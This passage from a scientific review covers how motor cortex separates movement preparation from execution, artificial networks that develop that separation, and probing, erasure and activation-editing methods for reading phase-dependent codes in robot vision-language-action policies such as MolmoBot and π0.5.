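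The timings also show that preparation doesn't have to finish before movement activity starts. On rapid trials, the preparatory pattern matched the cued pattern most strongly about 65 milliseconds before the hand moved in one monkey and about 75 milliseconds before in the other. By then, activity in the movement subspace had already begun to change. The long wait in an ordinary delayed reach makes the two stages look more separate than they have to be.

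Lara and colleagues had to account for an earlier experiment, led by Ames, in which activity on trials without a delay bypassed the state it reached during a long delay. The circuit model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* offers a way to reconcile the two results. In the model, preparatory activity has to be accurate only along the directions that will affect the later movement. It converges quickly along those directions, but along others it can end up in different places, depending on the length of the delay and the network's earlier activity. Two reaches can therefore begin from visibly different states even when their preparatory activity matches along the directions that affect movement.

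### A target that moves at the last moment

In *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task*, Ames, Ryu and Shenoy (2019) studied what happens when a monkey has to change a reach it has already prepared. On 20% of trials, the target jumped to a new position after the go cue but before the hand moved. If the jump came early enough, the monkey reached for the new target from the start; otherwise, it began reaching towards the old target and changed course on the way.

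The monkeys needed about 160 milliseconds between the jump and the start of the movement to aim fully at the new target. Their ordinary reaction times averaged 335 and 282 milliseconds. Preparing a reach thus took much less time than starting one normally does, which agrees with the brief preparation that Lara and colleagues saw. Which target the hand first headed for depended on whether the jump came before or after the change in the timing signal. Ames and colleagues estimated when that change happened on each trial with a decoder trained on ordinary reaches. Using the order of the jump and the change, and the time between them, they could predict the hand's first target with a median accuracy of 87% in one monkey and 74% in the other.

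The study compared two hypotheses about what happens when the target jumps late. The activity might go straight from the movement pattern for the old target to the pattern for the new one. The preparatory subspace should then stay quiet, because by that stage of an ordinary reach its activity hardly differs between targets. Alternatively, the brain might have to prepare the correction as it prepares any reach, and the preparatory subspace would become active again while the arm was moving.

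The recordings are evidence that the monkey prepared again after a late jump. Activity in the preparatory subspace departed widely from its usual course while the movement subspace was also active, and Ames and colleagues conclude that the monkey was preparing one movement while making another. If preparation and movement had shared the same directions, the activity for the correction would have been mixed with the activity driving the arm and would have been very hard to detect.

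This evidence is weaker on what the preparatory subspace contained. The main measure was the distance between activity after the target jumped and activity on ordinary reaches to the new target. A large distance shows that the preparatory directions were active, but not that they held the usual plan for the new target. The distance was larger than the normal difference between the two targets, and in an example from one monkey the activity first moved the wrong way. This activity may have been an exaggerated correction rather than a second normal plan.

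The result still limits general claims about when the preparatory subspace is active. The subspace becomes active when the monkey has a new movement to prepare, which is usually before the arm moves. It is therefore quiet during an ordinary reach, but after a late jump it becomes active while the arm is moving.

### Preparing the next reach during the present one

A late jump forces the monkey to replace its plan, whereas a quick sequence lets it carry out the first plan but requires it to have the second ready in time. Practice makes such sequences faster, and a common explanation is that the brain fuses the movements into a single unit. Zimnik and Churchland (2020), in *Generation of Rapid Sequences by Motor Cortex*, tested this explanation with two monkeys that had practised pairs of reaches extensively. They compared the pairs with the same reaches made singly or with a pause between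 them, and split the neural activity into parts for preparation, initiation and execution.

They found none of the effects expected from fusion in any of the three. Each reach in a rapid pair involved the same events as a single reach, but the monkey prepared the second reach while still making the first. Unlike the correction after a target jump, this overlap was planned. It suggests that the motor cortex can regularly hold the next movement in one set of directions while another set drives the current one.

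Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplicative joint coding in preparatory activity for reaching sequence*, found that the two plans are less independent before the first reach. Their monkeys saw the cues for both reaches at the same time and had to remember them. During preparation, part of the neural activity combined the two reaches multiplicatively. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron's firing rate is the product of a value for the first reach (10 for right, 4 for left) and a value for the second (2 for up, 1 for down). Changing the second reach from up to down lowers the rate by 10 if the first reach is to the right, but only by 4 if it is to the left. If the two values were added instead, the change would be the same in both cases. A decoder for the second reach fitted only to trials with a rightward first reach could therefore give wrong answers on trials with a leftward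 one.

Wang and colleagues found that the code became additive during execution. This fits better with Zimnik and Churchland's account of overlapping but separate events, and the two studies may partly describe different moments. Their tasks also differed, and a well-practised pair of movements may need less joint planning than one the monkey has to remember.

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* argues more strongly for an integrated plan. An artificial network trained first on single reaches matched neural activity in a double-reach task much less closely than one trained on double reaches from the start. This may mean that a sequence needs its own plan, but the comparison is between artificial networks, and early training on single reaches could have made the later task harder to learn for other reasons. The paper also cites human brain-imaging studies in which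 combining the patterns for single movements could fully account for activity during sequences in the primary motor cortex, but not in premotor and parietal areas. The plans for two movements may therefore look more independent in some brain areas than in others.

In *Motor Networks*, Churchland treats preparation as one case of a more general mechanism, in which inputs can change activity in output-null directions at any time and so affect what the network does next. The brain may use this mechanism before a reach, when correcting or cancelling a movement, and during movement sequences.

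### What happens when researchers disrupt a plan

These recordings show when preparatory activity occurs, but testing whether it matters requires disrupting it. Churchland and Shenoy did this in monkeys in 2007, using stimulation during the delay. A monkey normally reacts faster after a delay, presumably because it has already prepared, and Lara and colleagues report that disrupting the delay activity removed this advantage. Ames and colleagues interpret the extra reaction time as time spent preparing the reach again. The slower reaction is hard to explain if delay activity is only a by-product of waiting. If the activity's function were to hold the arm back, disrupting it should, if anything, have let the movement start sooner.

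Experiments in mice show that a disturbed plan can recover or change. In work that Almani and colleagues review, mice waited through a delay before licking in one of two directions, and researchers used light to disturb activity in a frontal motor area during the wait. The activity returned to the state for the instructed direction on trials where the mouse then licked correctly, but switched to the state for the other direction on trials where it chose wrongly. This would be expected if each plan is an attractor, a state that the network returns to after a small disturbance but leaves for another after a large one.

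Neither stimulation nor light gives the experimenter precise control over the plan, because each affects many neurons at once and may also change activity outside the preparatory directions. The monkey results show that delay activity helps the reach start promptly, and the mouse results link it to the choice of action, but neither establishes that the preparatory subspace in particular carries the information that shapes the movement. To test that, a researcher would have to replace the preparatory pattern for one target with the pattern for another, leave the rest of the activity unchanged, and see where the arm goes.

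### How general is the separation?

*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* extends the question beyond the motor cortex. The researchers recorded 15,406 units (single neurons or small groups of them) across 51 brain regions in 15 trained mice. Each mouse kept still while it watched a moving pattern whose speed fluctuated, and licked a spout when it detected a lasting increase. The task had no imposed delay or separate go cue, so the mouse had to decide when it had seen enough to respond.

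Before the lick, preparatory activity lay mainly in movement-null directions in every region where this could be analysed. Activity then shifted into the movement directions almost simultaneously across the brain, and in most regions with preparatory activity the null component fell sharply just after the lick began. Outside the early visual areas, responses to brief increases in the pattern's speed also lay along the main null direction. Evidence for licking could therefore build up across much of the brain without moving the tongue.

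The study is less decisive about separate plans than its scale suggests. The researchers defined the null directions as perpendicular to the movement directions, so the finding is about where activity occurred, not the angle between the two sets. They defined the movement directions using brain nuclei that are quiet until the mouse licks. The fit covered a window around the lick, so it may have favoured directions that are also quiet beforehand. The mice also had only one action to prepare, so the experiment could not test whether their preparatory activity reflected a plan for a specific action or just readiness to act, as the timing signal does in monkeys. The researchers call for tests in tasks with several possible responses.

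In eye-movement recordings, however, Darlington and Lisberger found that activity reorganised only partially between preparation and movement. The degree of separation also varied in the reaching experiments. In one of Ames and colleagues' monkeys, the movement directions accounted for just 1% of the differences between reaches during the delay. In the other, they accounted for 11%, and the preparatory directions still accounted for 9% during the movement. Ames and colleagues recorded fewer neurons at a time in the second monkey, and only from premotor cortex, so it is hard to tell whether its brain separated preparation from movement less or the recordings captured the separation less well.

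Two subspaces are also too few to describe what the motor cortex does. Ames and colleagues needed a third set of directions for timing even in a simple reach, and Amematsro and colleagues' force-tracking task involved many more. All these animals performed short, heavily trained movements. In natural behaviour, an animal may reach, grip and adjust its posture with no trial structure, so it isn't clear that its neural activity should be divided into "preparation" and "movement".

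The current view depends less on a strict division into two stages. Churchland and Shenoy's review, *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), describes a broader shift in the field from the tuning of single neurons to patterns across the population. They regard output-null patterns as essential to the whole computation. On this view, output-null activity can matter throughout a movement, and the delay period is when researchers can observe it most easily.

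Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, tested whether the rules that govern the activity change between preparation and movement, as well as its directions. They fitted artificial recurrent networks to recordings from monkeys making delayed reaches, and let the connections differ between the two phases. Activity in most directions died away quickly in the networks fitted to preparation, but persisted longer in those fitted to movement, where it was close to growing instead of decaying. The dynamics during movement were the same for every reach direction, as the starting-state account requires.

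However, the change between phases may come from the input rather than the connections. The fitted networks receive no outside input, so if another brain area sends the motor cortex a new signal when movement starts, they can reproduce its effect only by changing their connections. Jamkhandi and colleagues also found a clear difference between phases only when they restricted the connections to a simple structure. Researchers cannot easily tell from recordings of part of a brain whether the connections or the input changed, but they can inspect both in an artificial network.

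## Artificial networks that separate preparation from execution

Several artificial networks that learned to move an arm developed largely separate activity patterns for preparing and making a movement, although their training did not require this. Researchers can change one part of such a network and run it again, so it is easier to find out why the separation arises. Knowing why would help us judge whether to expect a similar separation in a robot policy.

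### Errors that matter only later

*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) treats preparation as a control problem. Its main model of the motor cortex has 200 neurons, whose firing rates determine the torques at the two joints of a simulated arm. The arm makes eight straight 20-centimetre reaches, and the network has a different starting state for each. During preparation, an outside input steers the network towards the starting state for the upcoming reach, and the movement begins when that input switches off.

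At any moment during preparation, we can ask how inaccurate the reach would be if it started now. Kao and colleagues call this the prospective motor error, C(x). The best input minimises

J = ∫ [C(x) + λR(u)] dt

where R(u) is the energy cost of the input and λ sets how much that cost counts. Because the formula adds up the error over time, the input has to reduce it quickly. Nothing in the formula rewards keeping preparation and movement in different directions.

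An error that has no effect on the arm when it occurs can still spoil the movement later. In the earlier example of a rotating state (x, y), only y drives the arm, and the state stays at (2, 0) before the movement. If a disturbance shifts it to (3, 0), the arm stays still because y is still zero. But once the state rotates, the drive to the arm peaks at 3 instead of 2, and the reach is too strong. The error was output-null when it occurred and became output-potent as the state rotated. Other errors never affect the arm, either because the network damps them or because they cancel in the output throughout the movement. In the model, only about eight directions have much effect on the later movement.

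The same distinction applies to experiments on robot policies that keep an internal state. An edit to that state may leave the current action unchanged but change a later one, so a researcher has to follow the rollout for a while before concluding that the policy doesn't use the edited information.

### Why fast preparation reduces the overlap

The best input uses feedback: it depends on how far the network is from a suitable starting state. Kao and colleagues compared it with a simpler, constant input that makes the desired starting state the network's resting point. The network was ready for an accurate reach after about 50 milliseconds with feedback, but its reaches were still badly distorted after 300 milliseconds with the constant input.

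The strategies also differed in how much preparatory activity overlapped with movement activity. Kao and colleagues computed the alignment index for three types of trained network and for recordings from two monkeys. In both monkeys, the index was far below the baseline for random directions, as Elsayed and colleagues had found. It was also low in the networks prepared with feedback, but much higher and close to the baseline in those prepared with a constant input.

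A short derivation shows where the overlap comes from. Suppose the network is linear and normally rests at 0. If it starts from state s and receives no input, it passes through a series of states s(t) that begins at s and dies away to 0. This is the movement. A constant input that makes s the resting point takes the network from 0 to s, and on the way it passes through

x(t) = s − s(t)

Apart from the constant s, preparation is the movement with its sign reversed. Both vary over time along the same directions, and preparation takes as long to settle as the movement takes to decay.

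Feedback removes much of this overlap because it quickly corrects errors along the directions that affect the later movement. Activity during the movement has to use those directions, or the arm would stop.

The starting states also tend to be at right angles to movement activity. Kao and colleagues attribute this to the growth of activity at the start of a movement, which occurs in both the networks and the monkeys. Activity that grew along the direction of the starting state would keep growing, so in a stable network it has to turn away from that direction. When they rebuilt each network to perform the same task without the initial growth, the starting states overlapped more with movement activity, as they had predicted.

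The model does not explain how the arm stays still during preparation, because Kao and colleagues built that in. They chose the output weights so that the finished starting states produce no torque, and they set the torque to zero throughout preparation because small leftover outputs made the hand drift. These assumptions alone can't account for the low overlap, since the networks with a constant input shared them. A more important limit for robotics is that the simulated reaches run without sensory feedback, so nothing corrects a bad start. A policy that receives new images during the movement benefits less from precise preparation.

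### Taking in the next movement early

Another model separated preparation from execution because of a different demand in its task. In *See and Copy*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2022) trained a pair of recurrent networks to copy drawings with a simulated arm. The first network turned each straight segment of a drawing into a code, and the second, with 1,024 units, turned the codes into activity for six muscles. The code for the next segment arrived seven time steps before the current segment ended, so the second network had to take in the code for one movement while making another, much like Zimnik and Churchland's monkeys.

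The top four principal components captured 97.7% of the preparatory activity, and another four captured 96.7% of the execution activity. The two sets were largely orthogonal, and the main execution component was orthogonal to all four preparatory ones. After training on drawings with at most two segments, the networks could draw much longer figures.

Duan and colleagues attribute the separation to the overlap in time between preparation and movement, since an incoming code that shared directions with the current movement would disturb the arm. This is plausible, but the overlap isn't necessary, because the networks of Kao and colleagues separated preparation from movement without ever doing both at once. The design may also contribute, because the code entered the second network only before each segment and switched off to start the movement. Preparatory activity may therefore simply lie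 along the directions that this input drives. Training a second version without the overlap would help distinguish these explanations.

### A robot arm with artificial muscles

In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation in a physical robot. They built a flexible arm with 12 artificial muscles, which contract when an electric current heats them. The controller contains a recurrent layer of 512 units, which carry information from one time step to the next. At each step, the controller receives the target position and sensory feedback, such as the position of the arm's tip, and sets the current for every muscle.

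The controller was trained in simulation with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to increase its reward. It lost reward for distance from the target and for using current, and gained a bonus for coming within 2 millimetres of the target, after which a new target appeared. Chen and colleagues randomly varied the properties of the simulated muscles during training. The controller then worked on the physical arm without further training, with a mean error below 5 millimetres.

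The task had no delay and no go cue, and the penalty for distance did not reward waiting. Chen and colleagues therefore had to choose where preparation ended. They counted the first 1.2 seconds, or five of the 60 time points in each recording, as preparation and the other 55 points as execution.

With this boundary, the leading components of the two periods were close to 90° apart, but the full subspaces were only partly separated. Chen and colleagues measured the separation with principal angles, which pair up the directions of two subspaces, starting with the closest pair. The angles are all 0° for identical subspaces and all 90° for orthogonal ones. Most of the measured angles were between 30° and 90°. At 30°, one direction captures 75% of the variance along the other (cos² 30° = 0.75), so some directions were largely shared. More than half of each period's variance lay outside the other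 period's subspace. In Lara and colleagues' monkeys, the preparatory directions captured only 3% and 4% of the movement variance.

The angle between the leading components is weak evidence on its own. Chen and colleagues calculated it after reducing the activity to 30 dimensions, where two random directions are on average about 82° apart. The angle also reflects how activity changed over time within a single reach, whereas Elsayed and colleagues measured how activity differed between reaches. A recurrent network may need a few steps to settle after a new target appears, which could give activity at the first five time points its own directions whether or not it contains a plan.

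Other findings fit better with preparation. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate mapping between activity and movement for each period, and a mapping from one period did not work in the other. Artificial data with the same basic statistics did not reproduce the relationships found within each period. However, the early mapping may have had little movement to fit, because the muscles have to warm up before they contract. After about 2,000 training episodes, the angle between the leading components rose suddenly towards 90°, just as the arm began to reach accurately. Several other properties of the network changed at the same time, so it isn't clear that the separation improved accuracy.

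Chen and colleagues also trained a feedforward network, which keeps no internal state between time steps. The recurrent controller's activity rotated during execution, as activity in the motor cortex does. The feedforward network's rotations were much weaker and less coherent, and the network was worse at reaching. Some of the resemblance to the motor cortex may therefore depend on an internal state that persists through the movement, which many VLAs lack.

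### Where a VLA could prepare

Monkeys prepare even when they can move at once, so it matters little that nobody makes a VLA wait for a go cue. The lack of a persistent state matters more. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how to build these policies, recommends adding a history only when the task needs one, since long histories slow the policy down and can teach it to rely on misleading cues. Without a history or memory, anything that resembles preparation has to be in the network's layers during a single query, in the action chunk or in the robot's pose.

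In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) found two stages in the layers of a world-action model, a policy that predicts future camera images along with its actions. At each step, this policy also retrieves a similar stretch of movement from a library of demonstrations by a different robot or a human hand. The task was to push a T-shaped block into a goal position. The researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much a layer draws on each part of its input, and compared it with an even spread over the image.

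At layer 10, attention from the part of the network that produces the actions peaked on the block in the retrieved images, at more than five times the level expected if attention were spread evenly. By layer 15, the peak had shifted to the position in the current camera view where the policy predicted the chunk would end, at 3.9 times the even level. Park and colleagues call these stages intake and commit. The same model trained without retrieval showed neither peak.

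Blocking attention to the retrieved movement at either layer reduced success. At one goal angle, for example, two of five successful runs became failures. But blocking it at layer 10 also turned two of five failed runs into successes. Park and colleagues chose these runs by their outcome, so if the policy's behaviour varies from run to run, some outcomes might have changed without any blocking.

VLAs without retrieval also use different layers for different functions. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the action changes. In π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, early to middle layer activations at the word for the target object determined which object the robot selected. Middle to late layers carried the movement's target location. *EWAM* (2026) is a model that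 also predicts future images. Hiding the video information in its first ten layers gave a score of 92%, compared with 0.25% for the middle ten and 66% for the last ten.

A strong effect in late layers does not by itself show that the policy commits to an action there. *Decodable Targets but Incorrect Actions* (2026) found that in another VLA, the effect of patching grew steadily from layer 10 to layer 26, whether the robot chose the right object or the wrong one. This may be partly because a late edit passes through fewer layers that could change its effect.

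These stages occur in different layers of a VLA within one query and repeat at the next query, so intake and commitment can occur during the reach and again during transport. In the motor cortex, by contrast, the same neurons change their patterns from preparation to execution. The stages in a VLA are therefore a reason to specify the layer, but not the phase of the task, in a claim about representation.

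*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* supports this with a test on a physical robot, in which π0.5's action expert could read from only three of the backbone's 18 layers. The robot completed 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the original policy. The policy can therefore get what it needs from the same few layers throughout a task, although the information in those layers may change from phase to phase.

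During a query, the action expert also turns random numbers into a trajectory over successive rounds. Jiang and colleagues found that a changed instruction generally had more effect on the predicted actions in later rounds. But the robot receives the new actions only after the last round, so the network doesn't need output-null directions to keep the arm still while it computes.

The action chunk has more in common with preparation, because it specifies movements that the robot has not yet made. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, gives a typical chunk length of half a second to two seconds. If the gripper closes in the second half of a chunk, the policy has planned the grasp while the arm is still reaching, much as a monkey can prepare a second reach during the first. But the actions not yet executed are a fixed list outside the network, and a policy that doesn't receive them as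 input cannot build on them at the next query.

The list can also delay a correction. A robot that carries out 25 actions at 50 per second may continue for half a second before it responds to a new image. That is about three times as long as Ames and colleagues' monkeys needed to aim fully at a new target. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes checking the planned actions in order and carrying them out only up to the first that fails the check.

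The robot's pose does persist between queries. If the open gripper is directly above the bowl, the next camera image shows this, and closing the gripper is an obvious next action. MolmoBot's phase clusters depend on evidence of this kind. But the robot has to move to adopt a pose, so this kind of preparation isn't output-null, whereas a monkey can finish preparing a movement before it visibly moves.

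Some policies are designed to keep an internal plan. *CT-VAM* (2026), a policy inspired by the cerebellum and thalamus, forms an intent from the instruction and the initial scene and doesn't need to process the instruction again at every control step. But this intent can influence every action, so it is closer to a standing goal than to a plan that has no effect until the movement starts.

### Separate experts for moving and for contact

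Some engineers build a division between phases into the policy. In *Move-Then-Operate*, Xu, Lei and colleagues use one expert to bring the gripper near an object, another to handle it, and a learned selector to choose between them. To train the selector, they had a multimodal language model label the phases using cues such as gripper speed. The policy averaged 68.9% success on RoboTwin2, a simulated benchmark, which they report as 24% above π0, and it reached its best performance in 40% fewer training steps.

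The arm moves in both of these phases, so the division is closer to the subskills in Amematsro and colleagues' force-tracking task than to preparation and execution. In that task, the motor cortex used different directions for different kinds of control. The result suggests that moving and handling differ enough for separate experts to help, though the extra expert and the phase labels may each account for part of the gain. It doesn't show that a single network would separate moving and handling internally.

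In a policy like this, a claim about the handling expert applies only while the selector is using it, and a probe fitted to one expert may not work on the other. *SkipVLA* (2026) goes further by using a conventional motion planner to move the arm between objects and the VLA to control the remaining steps. While the planner is in control, the VLA's representations cannot affect the arm. Most VLAs have no such boundary in their design, so any division between phases has to be found in their activations.

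## How a policy's internal code changes during an episode

Neuroscientists have a standard way of checking whether the form in which a brain holds information changes over time. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, call it temporal generalisation. A researcher trains a classifier on brain activity at one moment of a trial, tests it at every other moment, and repeats this for each moment. The scores form a table with a row for each training time and a column for each test time. For a robot policy, task phases can replace moments, so that a probe trained on reaching is also tested on grasping, transport and placing.

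The diagonal of the table, where training and test times match, shows only when the information is present. King and Dehaene simulated a single lasting pattern of activity, a chain of different patterns, and an earlier pattern that returns. All three produced the same diagonal but differed in the rest of the table. With a single lasting pattern, every classifier works at every time and the high scores form a square, whereas in a chain each classifier works only near its own training time.

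Both kinds of table occur in recordings of brain activity. When people heard an unexpected sound, classifiers could detect the surprise in their brain activity from about 100 to 400 milliseconds afterwards, but each classifier worked only briefly, which gave a diagonal. A later response to rare melodies gave a square. One visual area produced a square in a simple attention task and a diagonal in a memory task, so the result depends on the task as well as the brain area.

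If a classifier trained at time A fails at time B, the code has not necessarily changed. The signal may be weaker at B, and a classifier trained on clear data and tested on noisy data does better than one trained on noisy data and tested on clear data. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* counts the code as changed only if classifiers fail in both directions, from A to B and from B to A, while each works at its own time. *Decoding Parametric Grip‐Force Anticipation From fMRI Data* therefore ran the test in both directions between the cue, delay and execution periods of a gripping task.

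*Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* found that the brain keeps representing speech sounds and words after they end. It proposes that the brain changes how it encodes each one over time to keep it from overlapping with the next. In a policy without memory, by contrast, the code can change during an episode only because the inputs change.

### How one probe can hide two codes

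Suppose a policy's activation has two entries and the target is either the stove bowl (+) or the cabinet bowl (−). While the robot reaches, the activation is +u or −u, with u = (1, 0). While it carries the bowl, the activation is +v or −v, with v = (0, 1). The two directions are orthogonal, so the code for the target has changed completely.

A probe with weights u + v = (1, 1) is unaffected by the change of phase. It outputs 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 for the stove bowl during the reach and 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 during the carry, and −1 for the cabinet bowl in both phases. Fitting a probe to equal amounts of data from both phases would also give these weights. A probe with weights u alone outputs 0 throughout the carry, so its accuracy there is no better than chance.

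With some noise, the table of results looks like this (the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each entry):

| Probe fitted to | Accuracy while reaching | Accuracy while carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching only (u) | 98% | 50% |
| Carrying only (v) | 50% | 98% |
| Both phases (u + v) | 92% | 92% |

The pooled probe scores a few points lower because it picks up noise from both entries but signal from only one at a time. Someone who saw only the 92% would have no reason to suspect two codes. With this probe, the feature would nearly meet Buurmeijer and colleagues' definition of an observable feature, which requires a single map that reads the feature for every input.

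Pooling can also hide information. If the carrying code were −u instead of v, the two phases would cancel and a pooled linear probe would find nothing, although a separate probe for each phase would do well. The reaching probe would be wrong on nearly every carrying example, so a score far below chance is a sign that the code is reversed rather than missing. King and Dehaene cite an experiment in which a classifier for an image's position, trained when the image appeared, fell below chance when it disappeared. Similarly, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that language models can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end.

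A probe can also score at chance when the code has not changed. Suppose the code stays at +u and −u, but every activation shifts by 3 along u when the carry begins. The reaching probe now outputs 4 for one bowl and 2 for the other. Both are positive, so it classifies every example as "stove bowl" and scores 50%. King and Dehaene prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which for two classes is the probability that a random stove-bowl example gets a higher output than a random cabinet-bowl one. Here the AUC is 100%, which correctly shows that the code has not changed. Using AUC matters for robot policies because their average activation can differ a lot between phases.

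We can also compare the probes' weights directly, using the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones such as u and v. (The alignment index compares whole sets of directions instead.) A further test is erasure, which removes the part of each activation that lies along a unit direction:

a′ = a − (a · u)u

Erasing u destroys the target information during the reach and leaves it untouched during the carry. If both phases used u, erasing it would destroy the information in both. Erasing the pooled probe's direction turns the reaching code into ±(0.5, −0.5) and the carrying code into ±(−0.5, 0.5), so a new probe could still read the target in either phase. Researchers who want to remove a piece of information therefore have to erase a direction, fit a new probe and repeat.

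### Coarse and fine codes for distance

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the study of MolmoBot, applied most of these tests to the distance between gripper and target. The researchers used a simulator that let them teleport the target to different places on a surface. They recorded the backbone's activations in 67,778 states from 905 scenes, with the target at most 70 centimetres from the gripper. They then split the states into two groups at a distance of 15 centimetres.

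The researchers erased up to 32 directions for one distance range at a time, near or far, and fitted new probes after each removal. Before any erasure, a probe explained 84% of the variance in distance among the far states. After the far directions were erased, a new probe explained almost none of it, while a probe for the near states still explained 71%. Erasing the near directions had the reverse effect, impairing the probe for near states much more than the one for far states.

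To compare directions, the researchers fitted a "meter" probe to distances with everything below 15 centimetres set to 15, and a "centimeter" probe to distances with everything above 15 set to 15. The cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.04. To test whether the fitting method alone could produce this result, the researchers made artificial activations that stored distance along a single direction, with added noise and differences between scenes. The same procedure gave a cosine of 0.95 on these. Probes fitted separately to the near and far states, without clipping the distances, gave 0.04 on the real activations and 0.92 on the artificial ones.

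The contrast between 0.04 and 0.95 overstates the evidence. When the researchers fitted the same probe separately to each half of the simulated houses, the two resulting probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.23, presumably because many different weightings predict the distance about equally well. Two probes for the same code can't be expected to agree more closely than that, so 0.04 should be compared with 0.23. The codes still seem to differ, but the erasure results are better evidence that they do.

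Other checks make it unlikely that the near code actually represents something else. The gripper's position did not predict distance among the near states, and less than 3% of the near direction lay in the subspaces for the gripper's and target's positions. The centimeter probe was just as accurate when the target touched only the surface under it, so the probe wasn't detecting contact.

The researchers teleported the target and recorded only the first four action chunks, so even the near states came from early in a run. The fine code therefore appeared because the target was close, even though little time had passed. The researchers suspect that numerical precision explains the split, since a single direction may not be able to cover the whole approach and also resolve the last centimetre.

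Their results for the direction to the target, as opposed to its distance, are harder to interpret. Near and far probes again had a low cosine similarity, 0.08 against a ceiling of 0.13, but a single probe worked about as well as separate ones at every range. The researchers conclude that one probe is enough. It is enough to read the direction, but as the u + v probe shows, this doesn't establish that the code is the same at every range. To establish that, they would need to fit a probe to one range and test it on the other.

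### Contact and phase

In an ordinary run, the gripper predictably touches the target just after the arm arrives and the fingers close. A probe for contact could therefore succeed by detecting the arm's position, the closing fingers or the stage of the task. To rule this out, a researcher can make contact happen when it normally wouldn't.

The MolmoBot researchers first fitted a contact probe to ordinary runs. It was right in 91.3% of states, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer. They then stopped 123 runs at various points and held the arm still. In some cases they created an early touch by moving the object towards the open gripper in one-centimetre steps until it made contact. In others they created a slip by pulling the object out of the gripper until contact broke. The probe still detected contact well above chance, although it had not been fitted to such states.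 Forcing the gripper closed during early touches didn't reduce detection, so the probe's accuracy didn't depend only on whether the fingers were open. The reverse check, with the gripper forced open during slips, gave only 24 usable cases.

Contact is probably more or less directly visible to MolmoBot, because a probe was able to read it from the wrist camera's part of the input at the backbone's first layer. The test doesn't show whether the policy uses this information.

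The code for task phase was less robust. A classifier fitted to the action expert's activations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for reach, grasp, transport and place) of 0.92, compared with 0.25 for guessing. But MolmoBot sees only two frames from each camera, the current one and one from eight steps earlier. The researchers showed it the current frame twice, so that nothing appeared to be moving, and compared the result with that of an ordinary query at the same moment.

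During the reach, this shifted the decoded phase towards grasp. It also made the policy close the gripper more often, raising the share of steps with a "closed" command by 43 percentage points. According to the researchers, MolmoBot has learned to treat a still arm as a sign that it is time to open or close the gripper, because the arm stops at those moments in the demonstrations. The code therefore partly follows movement rather than the robot's actual place in the task, which someone relying on the 0.92 would have missed.

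The same pause had a different effect just before the robot released the object. The decoded phase mostly stayed at "place", which was correct, but the share of "closed" commands fell by 68 percentage points, so the gripper opened early. The decoded phase therefore leaves out something that controls the gripper. The result for reaching also does not prove that the phase code makes the gripper close, because the pause changed the input and could have affected the phase code and the gripper separately. Testing this would require editing the phase code while leaving the images unchanged.

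### Edits to beliefs and edits to commands

When researchers edit a policy's internal code, the robot may do the opposite of what they expect. The MolmoBot study explains this by distinguishing what it calls "beliefs," activations that encode the policy's estimate of its situation, from activations that encode what the policy is about to do, which we call "commands" here.

The wrist angle is a belief in this sense. The wrist joint can turn 172.8° either way, so it can't complete a full circle. As the researchers turned it through its range, the action expert's activations traced an open arc whose ends were far apart, even though the wrist's positions there differ by only 14°. Because no single steering direction fits a curved path, the researchers trained a small network to map the arc onto a circle, rotated the point on the circle by the angle they wanted, and converted the change back into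 an edit to the activations.

After a single edit of 20° or 40° to the policy's internal reading of the wrist angle, the wrist turned in the opposite direction over the next eight steps, by about 0.33° for each degree of the edit. This makes sense if the policy is correcting an apparent error. If its target is 0° and the edit adds 20° to the reading, the policy will turn the wrist back. If the researcher renews the edit at every query, the reading stays 20° too high, and the wrist comes to rest only when its true angle is −20°. Edits held for 32 steps turned the wrist in the opposite direction by 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the edit. The sample was small, with seven scenes for single edits and six for held ones, but the direction of the effect fits the explanation well.

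For the gripper, the researchers searched for edits to a late layer of the action expert that would reverse the gripper's command while keeping the arm where it was. The search ensured that each edit would change the command, but it did not ensure that the edits would resemble one another. Even so, a single component accounted for about 70% of their variance, and it separated open from closed almost as well as the full activation did. Edits that closed the gripper before a grasp and edits that opened it afterwards also pointed towards each other's starting states. The gripper command therefore seems to keep roughly the same code before and after the grasp, unlike distance. The researchers computed these effects from the planned actions and did not test the edits on the robot.

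The gripper command also illustrates the difference between information a probe can decode and information the policy uses. By layer 28 of the backbone, a probe could still decode the command, but edits reversed it no more often than a control edit did. The action expert reads each backbone layer at the matching depth, so an edit that late may have too few layers left to take effect.

Researchers comparing phases must decide how to score an edit. An edit that moves the wrist the wrong way may be scored as a failure, but it has still changed the behaviour. An edit may also have opposite effects in two phases if the edited direction encodes a belief in one and a command in the other. Testing an edit at different moments of a run is a separate experiment from comparing the policy's internal codes across phases.

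### The same codes on real-robot data

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 using DROID, a collection of recordings from physical robots. All three models had separate coarse and fine codes for distance, and the split was sharper in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 than in MolmoBot, which was trained only in simulation. Linear probes explained 78% to 92% of the variance in gripper position and 52% to 69% in wrist orientation. The gripper edits again had a main component, which accounted for 59% of their variance in π0.5 and 31% in MolmoAct2. Applying that component alone reversed the gripper command in 94% to 96% of attempts, but it also disturbed the arm. In both of these models, a classifier could identify the four phases from the internal representations, and reaching and transport occupied separate regions.

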